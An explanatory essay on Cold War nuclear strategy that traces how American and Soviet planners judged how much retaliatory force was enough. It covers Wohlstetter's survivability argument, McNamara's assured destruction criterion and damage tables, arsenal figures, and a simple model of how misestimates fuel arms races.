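# Why Nuclear Rivals Disagreed About How Much Retaliatory Force Was Enough

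## What a retaliatory force is for

For most of the Cold War (late 1940s to 1991), the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike the other's cities with nuclear weapons, and neither had a dependable defence against them. Both governments relied instead on deterrence, which meant trying to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with so much damage that attacking would not be worth it. American and Soviet planners reached different conclusions about how large a force this threat required, and they often misread each other's. By 1986 the two countries together had more than 22,000 strategic warheads, meaning those carried by missiles or bombers with the range to strike the rival's homeland, although some American analysts had thought since the 1950s that a small force would be enough.

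Planners called the amount of damage required for deterrence "unacceptable damage". A rival's deterrence threshold is the least retaliatory damage that would in fact dissuade that rival. Nobody can look this threshold up because, if it exists at all, it depends on what a few leaders on the other side would think in a crisis that has not happened yet.

### Why only surviving weapons count

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, disputed an assumption many writers made in the 1950s, that any nuclear arsenal deters automatically. He used an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, facing a United States with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere thought that even then only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that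 Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that if the bombers were kept at ten separate bases, in extremely strong shelters, the chance that one of them would survive an attack of that size was about one in a million.

So deterrence depends on the retaliatory force, or second-strike force, meaning the weapons a state could still deliver after absorbing a first attack. Wohlstetter lists six requirements for such a force. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, year after year. It must survive the attack. Someone with authority must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles must have enough range to reach enemy territory, and they must penetrate its defences. Their warheads must then destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered, dispersed or evacuated.

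A retaliatory force loses missiles at several stages, and the losses compound. Take an invented example of a force with 1,000 missiles. If 30 percent survive the attack, 90 percent of the survivors receive the order, 80 percent of those fly properly and 70 percent of those get through the defences, about 150 arrive. If only 10 percent survive the attack, about 50 arrive, although the peacetime count is 1,000 in both cases.

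The effect on costs can be large enough to reverse a choice between weapons. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, compared two missiles in a budget paper for the president, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Minuteman II sat in fixed silos on land, and Polaris A-3 went to sea in submarines. Over ten years a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris, which makes Minuteman look like the bargain. But if one counts only the payload that would work and would survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost was $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. (Against a light attack Minuteman stayed far cheaper, at $6.9 million.)

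The rival also has to know about the force and believe in it. McNamara said in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) that the ability to retaliate must be real, and that a potential attacker must believe both that it is real and that the Americans would use it. He also distinguished two meanings of "first-strike capability". It could mean the ability to shoot first, which any nuclear power has, but it usually has the stronger meaning of being able to eliminate the other side's retaliatory force. A state whose rival can do that has lost its deterrent.

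### Deterring a war and limiting its damage

War might start despite the threat of retaliation, through an accident or a misjudged crisis. Damage limitation means reducing the harm a state would suffer in such a war. The state can try to destroy enemy weapons before launch, shoot them down in flight, or shelter its population. Counterforce means aiming at the rival's weapons and command posts instead of its cities and industry. McNamara argued for it publicly in his *"No Cities" Speech* (1962), but he soon shifted his emphasis to assured destruction, which sized American forces by the share of Soviet population and industry they could destroy in retaliation.

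In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) argued for damage limitation and against "minimum deterrence", the theory that a country needs only a small force able to hit cities. They granted that no combination of counterforce and defences would let the United States come out of a general war unscathed, but argued that such measures could still make a significant difference to the size of the disaster and the terms on which the war ended. They thought it reckless to have no plan for fighting a war, since one might start through miscalculation or a change in technology might undo the deterrent.

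The main objection to limiting damage is that the other side can respond by adding weapons. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year studying the full range of programmes for limiting damage to the United States. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, and for less money. McNamara made a similar point about missile defence. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records his argument that a heavy American defence would give Soviet planners a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it.

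Kent's finding doesn't fully answer Wohlstetter and Rowen's argument. They wanted insurance against an unplanned war, and insurance can be worth having even at a bad price. But the finding does undermine the hope that a country can buy protection against a rival willing to respond.

A rival also has trouble telling damage limitation from preparation for a first strike, and this problem matters more for the disagreement between the two countries. A missile that can destroy a silo in the middle of a war can also destroy it at the start. McNamara told President Johnson that each side seemed to see the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat, and he took the placement of the newest Soviet missiles in dispersed and hardened silos as a sign of that worry. A government that thinks mutual vulnerability will last can stop trying to escape it and keep only a secure second-strike force. Milne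 (2017) wrote a dissertation on whether nuclear rivals do see mutual vulnerability as inescapable.

### Four judgements in one question

To decide how much retaliatory force is enough, planners have to make at least four judgements: what damage would dissuade the rival, how many of their own weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets, what the rival has or will build, and what the rival wants its own force for. Two governments can differ on all four.

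Advocates of minimum deterrence had in mind a retaliatory strike that would kill about ten million Soviets, a quarter of the inhabitants of the 135 largest cities. Wohlstetter and Rowen thought this too low. They noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and had recovered. Their better argument is that deterrence depends on comparative risks. In a bad enough crisis, a Soviet leader would weigh ten million dead against the chance that the Americans were about to strike first and kill perhaps 150 million, rather than against peace. If he compared only expected deaths (the calculation is an illustration, not theirs), the certain loss of ten million would no longer deter him once he put that chance above one in fifteen. The damage needed to deter therefore varies with the crisis. It also varies with the rival, and they expected deterring China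 to require something quite different from deterring the Soviet Union. They gave no exact figure and said that no exact line existed, though they wanted to be able to threaten many times ten million deaths.

How many of a country's weapons would survive an attack depends on how the enemy attacks. Wohlstetter complained about what he called "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", in which Soviet bombers flew over the Arctic, straight through the American radar line, and gave plenty of warning. He also pointed out that American planners might not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how accurate they were, but Soviet planners would have a much better idea. The two sides could therefore reach different estimates of how much of the American force would survive, and deterrence depends on the Soviet estimate.

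Forces take years to build, so planners must estimate the rival's future arsenal as well as its present one. American estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the late 1950s many Americans expected a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but there was no such lead. McNamara's draft memorandum then guessed too low, projecting between 660 and 1,000 Soviet ICBM launchers in 1971. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, a count by Norris and Cochran for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 1,361 at the end of 1970 and 1,511 a year later. Some later intelligence projections were too high. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), they had the Soviet Union reaching as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, while Norris and Cochran count 6,420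 for 1985.

A rival's purpose is even harder to determine, because satellites can't photograph it. In 1995 the Pentagon contractor BDM completed a study based on interviews with former senior Soviet officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) later made the study public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Virtually all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike. Part of their evidence came from views of American missile fields from above, which showed silos rather close together with relatively poor overhead cover. The Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike.

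McNamara, for his part, said in 1967 that he could not be certain whether the Soviet Union was seeking a first-strike capability. He believed that it was not, and he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, since the United States would keep enough retaliatory force whatever Soviet leaders intended. That may have been a sound rule for sizing American forces. It was no help with how those forces looked from Moscow, where, by the interviewees' account, fear of a surprise attack led military leaders in the 1960s to seek the means to strike pre-emptively. (These are recollections from decades later, so the motives may have become tidier in the telling.)

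Planners who know little about a rival tend to predict what it will do by assuming that it reasons, values or measures things as they do. This is called mirror-imaging. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, examines mental errors of this kind. In a small example from his memorandum, McNamara tried to work out how Soviet planners would react to American forces by asking whether those forces left them with a satisfactory "Assured Destruction capability", which was the American measure. The assumption was reasonable and might be correct for another rival, but the prediction had no basis if Soviet planners measured their force in some other way.

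Governments can also avoid most of this by matching the other side. Parity is rough equality in strategic forces, regardless of what each side needs for retaliation. Its great attraction is that it can be counted. It is a poor guide to deterrence, since a state with half its rival's weapons may be able to retaliate devastatingly, while a state with equal numbers may not if its weapons are easy to destroy. Leaders still cared about parity. In the records from the 1960s and 1970s collected by the National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, neither superpower was willing to be in an "inferior" position.

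### The two arsenals, 1960 to 1986

The launcher figures below come from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran. A launcher is a bomber, a silo or pad, or a submarine's missile tube. The warhead figures come from the later edition by Norris and Cochran, who revised some of the American numbers upwards.

| End of year | US launchers | Soviet launchers | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
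|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1,559 | 138 | 3,127 | 354 |
| 1965 | 1,888 | 463 | 4,703 | 829 |
| 1970 | 2,100 | 1,835 | 5,239 | 2,216 |
| 1980 | 2,022 | 2,545 | 10,608 | 7,480 |
| 1986 | 1,957 | 2,506 | 12,386 | 10,108 |

In 1960 the United States had nearly nine times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, and all but 44 of the American warheads were on bombers. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in launchers in 1972 but still trailed in warheads in 1986, so which country was ahead between those years depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. American launcher numbers barely changed after 1965, but warheads more than doubled because of the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Soviet MIRVs followed a few years later. The 1,361 Soviet ICBMs of 1970 count as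 one warhead each, while the 1,398 of 1986 carried 6,420 warheads.

These totals count weapons in place before an attack, but the two countries differed greatly in what share they kept ready. Norris and Cochran estimate that American commanders kept about two-thirds of their operational weapons on alert. Soviet commanders kept more than 80 percent of their ICBMs on alert but none of their bombers, and had only 15 to 20 percent of their missile submarines at sea. Even in a year when the totals were close, a surprise attack would have left the two countries with very different retaliatory forces.

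The table also leaves out shorter-range and battlefield weapons. According to Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010), the whole American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, nearly six times the strategic count for that year. The Soviet columns are less certain than the American ones because Soviet governments published almost nothing, so the counts are based mainly on official American estimates. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, later raised the Soviet warhead figures to 2,327 for 1970 and 10,212 for 1986. The Pentagon published lower figures for both countries, with 4,000 American and 1,800 Soviet warheads at the end of 1970.

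## How a wrong estimate makes both sides build too much

Those arsenals may have grown partly because each side overestimated what it would take to deter the other. A small model shows how one such error affects both forces.

Two sides, A and B, want only to deter each other, and they own N_A and N_B weapons. If B attacks first and fires everything at A's weapons, each attacking weapon destroys k of them, which leaves A with N_A − kN_B. A share r of the survivors then arrives on target. Let T be the number of arriving weapons that A thinks would dissuade B. T is A's estimate of B's deterrence threshold, counted in weapons instead of deaths or ruined factories. (American planners in the 1960s derived theirs from the assured destruction criterion.) A has enough when

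r(N_A − kN_B) ≥ T

The smallest force that passes this test is

N_A = T/r + kN_B

The first term is the force A would need if nothing could destroy its weapons on the ground. The second is the force A would need to replace what B's attack would destroy. B calculates its requirement the same way, from its estimate of A's threshold and the size of A's force.

*A Strategic Force Deterrence Model* (Waddell, 1961), written at the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, sets out nearly the same equation and credits the idea to Dalimil Kybal of the Lockheed aircraft company. Waddell admitted that the choice of an intolerable level of damage was "largely arbitrary", which left the line between enough force and too little unclear. He still thought the model was useful unless the uncertainties amounted to almost complete ignorance.

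### One wrong guess, worked through

Suppose 80 percent of surviving weapons arrive (r = 0.8), each attacking weapon destroys half a weapon on average (k = 0.5), and 40 arriving weapons really would deter either side (T = 40). Then T/r is 50, so each side needs 50 weapons plus half the number its rival has. If the forces are equal, N = 50 + 0.5N, so N is 100. An attack by 100 weapons would then destroy 50 of the other side's 100, and 80 percent of the remaining 50, or 40, would arrive in retaliation.

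Now let A alone put B's threshold at 400. Its T/r jumps to 500, and with B still at 100 it builds up to 550. B has not changed its mind about anything, but 550 weapons could destroy its whole force, so it goes to 325. Those 325 threaten more of A's weapons than before, and A goes to about 663. B follows to 381, A to 691, and the steps keep shrinking. To find where they end, put B's equation inside A's:

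N_A = 500 + 0.5(50 + 0.5N_A) = 525 + 0.25N_A

That gives A 700 weapons, and B 50 + 350 = 400.

B judged A correctly throughout but still had to quadruple its force, from 100 weapons to 400. It gained nothing, since after an attack by A it could deliver 40 weapons, the same number as before. A could deliver 400, ten times what would have deterred B. If A had judged B correctly, 900 of the weapons they built would have been unnecessary. A's analysts could also easily take B's growth as evidence that they had been right to worry.

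If B's leaders also refuse, for political reasons, to own fewer weapons than A, then N_B equals N_A. A's equation becomes N_A = 500 + 0.5N_A, and both sides end up with 1,000 weapons.

Both sides can also build too much when they know each other's thresholds exactly. If both use the correct figure of 40 but believe that each attacking weapon destroys 0.9 of a weapon, each side needs N = 50 + 0.9N weapons and builds 500. With equal forces, the requirement is 50/(1 − k), where k is the number of weapons each attacking weapon is believed to destroy, and it rises steeply as k approaches 1. If only A makes this mistake, A builds about 173 weapons and B about 136, so most of the excess when both make it comes from the two errors compounding.

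| What the sides assume | A builds | B builds | A could deliver after an attack | B could deliver after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge correctly | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| A puts B's threshold at 400 | 700 | 400 | 400 | 40 |
| The same, and B insists on equality | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Thresholds correct, both assume k = 0.9 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 200 |

The last two columns use the true k of 0.5. Miscounting the other side's weapons does less harm in this model. If A believes B has 100 more weapons than B actually has, and everything else is right, A's force settles at about 167 weapons and B's at about 133.

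### When k reaches 1

At k = 1, each side needs 50 more weapons than the other, so they can't both have enough. Starting from 100 each, A goes to 150, B to 200, A to 250, and so on for as long as they can afford it. When k is above 1, each step is larger than the last. If the two sides have different values of k, the race settles only if the product of the two values is below 1.

The value can exceed 1 because MIRVs put several warheads on one missile, so one attacking warhead can destroy more than one. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) defines the equivalent ratio as the chance that a warhead destroys a silo multiplied by the number of warheads inside. If that chance is 60 percent and the missile inside carries three warheads, the ratio is 1.8.

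The endless race is partly an artefact of the straight-line arithmetic, though, because the second and third warheads aimed at a silo often hit one that has already been destroyed. Suppose both sides have only three-warhead missiles and can send three warheads at each enemy silo, and each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying it. Then 6.4 percent of the silos survive (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If each side had about 260 missiles, about 50 of its warheads would survive an attack and 40 would reach their targets. The race would therefore stop, but only at about 780 warheads a side. It seems safer to read k = 1 as a sign that requirements are about to become enormous than as a literal prediction that they will be infinite.

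In this arithmetic, a higher k always makes matters worse. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is not always so. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and their welfare first falls and then rises as attack becomes easier. The states still do best when defence has a strong advantage, because peace then needs few arms.

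### Why planners guess high

A planner who sets T too low may get a war, while one who sets it too high wastes money. Suppose A's planners think B's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 20 to 100 arriving weapons, so their best guess is 60. Each further weapon, up to 100, lowers the probability that they have guessed too low by 1/80. If there is any real chance that an undeterred B would attack, the harm from a nuclear war so far exceeds the price of 80 weapons that they should buy all the way to 100. The planners then end up 40 weapons above their best guess without having made a mistake in reasoning.

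McNamara made this a rule in his 1967 speech, saying the United States must be "conservative in all our estimates" of an aggressor's capabilities and intentions and assume "a worst plausible case". An official Pentagon summary of his views, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, likewise says the force should be measured under the worst conditions one could reasonably assume for the start of a war. The effects of caution compound when planners apply it to every estimate. If both sides in the model take T as 60 instead of 40, r as 0.6 instead of 0.8 and k as 0.7 instead of 0.5, each builds 333 weapons instead of 100, although no single assumption is outlandish.

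According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued that if the Russians were aggressive, an American build-up would be needed, and if they were not, it would only waste money. That would be true if B's force had stayed the same, but A's overestimate led A to buy 600 extra weapons and raised B's force from 100 to 400. In A's worst case, where a war still begins by accident or in a panic and B fires first at A's cities, 320 weapons would arrive instead of 80.

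Organisations have their own reasons for accepting high figures. Jervis describes in *Deterrence and Perception* how British officials in the 1930s overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25. They had extrapolated from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody produced a competing study. The Royal Air Force owed its existence as a separate service to the belief that bombing cities worked. Hardly anyone had a motive to check the figures, since supporters of appeasing Hitler could use them to argue that war would be unbearable, while those who wanted to resist him could use them to argue for a bigger air force.

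The British case also complicates the argument, because exaggerated fear helped to deter Britain. An overestimate can make a government more cautious as well as better armed. Wohlstetter raised a related objection in "Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?" (1976), reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). He argued that a large enough threat may make a response look futile, and McNamara had used the same reasoning against a heavy missile defence. Wohlstetter also did not think the United States had been racing. Its budget for strategic forces, in 1976 dollars, fell from $32.6 billion in fiscal year 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976, and in the 1960s its official forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers were mostly too low.

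The budget figures are weaker evidence against a build-up than they seem. Wohlstetter himself said new technology had made strategic forces cheaper, and American warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s while spending was far below its earlier peak. The low forecasts are stronger evidence against blaming the whole build-up on inflated counts of Soviet weapons. But they don't rule out the errors in the table above, where A counts B's weapons correctly but misjudges what would deter B or what B's weapons could destroy.

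### Older models of the same process

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the best-known equations for an arms race. Smith (2020) reviews them in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Each country's arms grow in reaction to the rival's arms, shrink under the burden of its own (Richardson called this fatigue), and get a constant push from grievance:

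rate of change of A's arms = reaction × B's arms − fatigue × A's arms + grievance

B has a matching equation. When A's arms stop changing, the left side is zero and

A's arms = (reaction/fatigue) × B's arms + grievance/fatigue

This has the same form as the force-sizing equation. Reaction divided by fatigue corresponds to k, and grievance divided by fatigue to T/r. If the product of the two countries' reactions equals the product of their fatigues, the two lines are parallel and in general never meet, as happened at k = 1.

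Richardson, however, said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", whereas A and B each calculate the smallest force that meets a defensive need and overbuild because one number in the calculation is wrong. Thinking further ahead may not help, either. Brito and Intriligator modeled countries that divide their income between consumption and arms. They proved that a finite resting point exists, and that it is stable if each country reacts only to the present situation. Its stability is in doubt if countries instead use the rival's current rate of building to predict its future force.

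Building up a nuclear force can sometimes make war less likely. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) used a model of a missile war to argue that a race to arm or to disarm can lead to either war or peace. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, explain the reasoning with a graph that plots one side's missiles against the other's. The "cone of mutual deterrence" contains every pair of forces with which either side could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage. In a "region of initiation" nearer the origin, a first strike could leave the victim with too few missiles to do that much damage.

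In the example above, the cone begins at 100 weapons each. At 60 each, an attack by all of A's weapons leaves B with 30, of which 24 arrive. That is below the threshold of 40, so either side could strike first and suffer only retaliation it would accept, and each knows this about the other. The two sides would leave this dangerous region by building up from 60 to 100 each, and enter it by disarming from 100 to 60. This is an argument against cutting forces carelessly, but it doesn't justify 700 or 1,000 weapons, because deterrence already holds at 100.

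When k is above 1, building up doesn't lead to safety even in this model. Waddell found that if both forces are vulnerable enough, large arsenals can let whichever side attacks first destroy the other's weapons and have plenty left over. He called this "negative deterrence". In the notation above, it appears once the product of the two sides' k values exceeds 1. Hiding or hardening weapons then does more good than buying more.

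### Spiral or deterrence

A's planners could answer all this by saying that B really is dangerous and that a low estimate would be worse. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the two sides of this disagreement as two models. In the deterrence model, or World War II model, the danger is an aggressor who underestimates other states' willingness to fight, and compromise may encourage the mistake. In the spiral model, or World War I model, two states have differences they could settle, but each takes the other for an aggressor and relies on threats, which confirm the other's fear. He thought supporters of the two models mostly disagreed about the intentions of the state in question.

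In the worked example, B answers A's weapons without drawing any conclusion about A's character, so the build-up needs no hostility. It resembles the kind of spiral that Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* traces to the security dilemma, in which a state's measures for its own safety also threaten others. Suspicion would make the build-up worse, because B might reason that a country with so many weapons must be determined to use them and would accept more punishment than B had supposed. Suppose each side raises its estimate of the other's threshold by 0.4 for every weapon the other adds. Each added weapon then calls for 0.5 weapons to replace losses and another 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 to meet the higher threshold. The total is 1, so any initial overestimate starts a race that never settles, even though the weapons have become no better at destroying each other.

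Jervis thought states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders with peaceful intentions assume everyone can see that their intentions are peaceful. He also warned against taking every escalation for a spiral. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile through the 1930s, and both sides misperceived each other, but Japan was determined to dominate China and the United States was determined to prevent it. The escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Rising weapon counts are ambiguous in the same way, since B would also go from 100 to 400 if it had planned to all along.

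### What the equations leave out

The model treats each side as a single planner with one purpose, but real weapons programmes have many sponsors. According to Smith, some scholars reject the action-reaction account and explain arms programmes by pressures inside each country. The data don't easily settle which explanation is right. Richardson took the exponential growth of military spending before 1914 as support for his equations, but two military-industrial lobbies could produce the same growth without either responding to the other country. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find only limited evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan looked like a good case from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both tested nuclear weapons.

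The model also treats T as fixed, although the real threshold shifts with the crisis, as Wohlstetter and Rowen argued. The value of k depends on what the victim does in the half hour after an attack begins. Brito and Intriligator allowed for the time missiles spend in flight. The victim can launch its own missiles in that time, so some of the attacking warheads hit empty silos. A government prepared to launch under attack therefore needs fewer weapons in theory, but it risks starting a war over a false alarm.

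The assumption that both sides want only to deter probably leaves out the most. Zagare and Kilgour point out that Intriligator and Brito's model presumes an incentive to attack, so only the cost of attacking holds either side back. A rival with no wish to attack would have a threshold of zero, and calculations about silos would not reveal that. A rival may also want more than deterrence. Suppose A tries to limit damage by holding B's retaliation to 20 arriving weapons, while B wants to be sure of delivering 40. No pair of forces satisfies both, at any value of k, and they can go on building indefinitely even if neither has misjudged anything.

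## How American planners put a number on enough

American planners had to choose a value for T, the number of arriving weapons that would deter the Soviet Union. McNamara did so in a December 1964 Department of Defense memorandum for President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would guarantee deterrence. But he thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost 25 percent of its people, about 55 million, and more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity. He called this "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation", so the threat of it should deter.

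This was the assured destruction criterion. American forces met it if they could do that much damage after absorbing a well-executed surprise attack.

According to Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), McNamara first set the standard at destroying 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and two-thirds of Soviet industry, then lowered it to 20 to 25 percent and half. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, gave the lower figures in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book quotes their description of the standard as a "judgment" by McNamara, which the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. The lower industrial share required about half as many warheads, since by the Pentagon's 1964 figures 100 one-megaton warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry, but destroying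 two-thirds would take slightly more than 200.

### Equivalent megatons and the damage table

Warheads vary greatly in power, and adding up their megatons gives a misleading total, because a bomb with eight times the yield doesn't destroy eight times the area. Planners therefore counted in equivalent megatons, which Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* describes as megatons weighted for the blast effects of different yields. The distance at which a bomb flattens a given kind of building grows with the cube root of its yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power:

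equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

A one-megaton warhead counts as 1. Eight warheads of 125 kilotons each have the same total yield but count as 2, since each flattens a quarter of the area that the larger one does.

The 1964 memorandum estimated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities if planners aimed them to kill as many people as possible. It assumed a Soviet population of 240 million.

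| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of population if everyone had fallout shelter | Share of industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 7% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 13% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 31% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 36% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 39% | 80% |

Enthoven and Smith's later table follows the same pattern, but the estimate of deaths from the first hundred warheads had risen by almost half in a few years. In this table, 100 equivalent megatons would kill 37 million people (15 percent) and destroy 59 percent of industry, and 200 would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. McNamara used different figures in his 1967 speech, saying that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the population and half of industry.

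The curve flattens because the attacker runs out of large cities. The Department of Defense projected that by 1970 the 100 largest Soviet cities would hold 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industry, while the next 100 would add only 6 and 9 percent. Moscow had 7.3 million people, but the cities ranked 151st to 200th averaged about 130,000. Beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people, each needing its own warhead.

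Four hundred warheads is a natural place to stop if one looks at industry, since doubling the attack to 800 would destroy only another three percent of it. Deaths level off much more slowly. Each extra warhead would kill about 210,000 people between 100 and 200, 110,000 between 200 and 400, and 65,000 between 400 and 800. Going from 400 to 800 would kill another 26 million people, slightly more than the first hundred would.

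The table therefore shows where additional warheads begin to add much less destruction, but not how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders. A planner who believed that they would accept 68 million deaths but not 94 million would have had a reason to buy the next 400 warheads, while one who believed that they would not accept 25 million could have stopped at 100.

One possible argument for 400 equivalent megatons over 200 is that 400 would still kill 21 percent of the Soviet population even if everyone had shelter, making it a cautious way to meet the lower standard. By Enthoven and Smith's figures, though, 200 already met that standard against a Soviet Union without universal shelters.

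### A ceiling on Air Force requests

*In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) reports a 1996 interview in which William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's advisers, recalled the aftermath of the "no cities" speech. If American missiles were to hit Soviet forces and spare cities, the number of possible targets was very large, and leaders of the Strategic Air Command asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking Kaufmann what the ceiling was, and assured destruction provided one. Kaufmann called the criterion a device "to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily", and also "a white lie".

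That is one man's recollection after more than thirty years, but documents from the time support a good deal of it. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, from 1961, compares the force McNamara wanted for 1967 with the one the Air Force and Navy wanted. His had 1,000 Minutemen, 100 of them mobile, while the services' had 2,600 and cost about $10 billion more over five years. The two forces performed identically against cities. After a Soviet attack, with middling luck, either could destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities and kill at least 32 percent of the population.

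The Air Force's larger force did better than McNamara's against military targets. In the middle case, it would destroy 25 percent of hardened Soviet missile sites, compared with 7 percent for McNamara's. McNamara later made damage to cities the main test of adequacy, and by that test the Air Force's extra missiles added nothing. The choice suited his side of the budget dispute, but he also had other reasons for it, including how easily Soviet planners could add more hardened missiles.

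The other services also had standards that suited them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, thought 232 warheads were enough to destroy the Soviet Union, according to Brookings. Fewer than fifteen of the Navy's Polaris submarines could carry that many, though he wanted a larger fleet so that enough would survive. General Maxwell Taylor, who wanted more money for the Army's conventional forces, thought a few hundred missiles would be enough.

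### Why 1,000 Minutemen

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen because Congress would find the number "acceptably large". McNamara could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. As Arms Control Wonk quotes him, Bundy acknowledged that critics had thought a smaller force would be enough. But the alternatives that mattered politically were the Air Force's, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles.

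The 1964 memorandum calculates how many Minutemen would be needed, with no help from bombers or submarines, to attack 150 cities containing a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of its industry. It gives 540 under expected conditions, and 950 if the Soviet Union defends 15 cities against missiles and fires 300 of its own ICBMs at the Minuteman silos. Although 950 is close to 1,000, the calculation doesn't contradict Bundy, because it doesn't explain why the United States needed that many Minutemen when it was also buying submarines and keeping bombers. Under expected conditions, either 640 Polaris missiles or 160 B-52 bombers could have attacked the same cities alone. Kaufmann recalled that McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 equivalent megatons, for a total of 1,200, which is six times the requirement in Enthoven and Smith's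 table.

The number also predates the argument for it. McNamara's 1961 plan already had 1,000 Minutemen, which he justified mainly by their ability to strike Soviet bomber bases and missile sites while holding back a reserve against cities. By 1963 the goal was 1,200, and a government official had written a sharp critique of the reasoning that the State Department has since published. The critic observed that the Pentagon had defended its missile goal by counterforce in 1961, damage limitation in 1962, and assured destruction in 1963. The planned total of land and submarine missiles hardly changed over those years (1,987, then 2,163, then 1,972), while the list of urgent Soviet targets shrank from 1,225 to 750. The critic suggested that the numbers might be the lowest the armed services would accept, and predicted that Enthoven would answer by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without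 changing the figures".

The prediction was a little unfair, since the Minuteman goal did come down. Planned production fell from 2,000 missiles to 1,600 and then to 1,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005). The criterion had little to do with the exact total, but the argument from diminishing returns probably helped McNamara hold it at 1,000.

### Preparing for a worse threat than expected

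The 1963 paper that the critic attacked shows how much of the force was insurance. It estimated the damage American forces could do after a Soviet first strike in 1969, with different numbers of Minuteman missiles alongside the bombers and submarines.

| Minutemen | Expected deaths | Deaths if everything goes badly | Expected industry destroyed | Industry destroyed if everything goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
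| 0 | 47% | 17% | 57% | 30% |
| 600 | 59% | 18% | 70% | 32% |
| 950 | 68% | 25% | 82% | 45% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 30% | 88% | 51% |

If things went as planners expected, the bombers and submarines alone would kill almost half the Soviet population, and no Minuteman missiles would be needed. The case for buying 1,200 depended on the two pessimistic columns. For these, planners assumed, among other things, that the Soviet Union had a nationwide shelter programme and missile defences around 10 to 15 cities, that its missiles were more numerous and more accurate than expected, and that American missiles were less reliable and easier to destroy.

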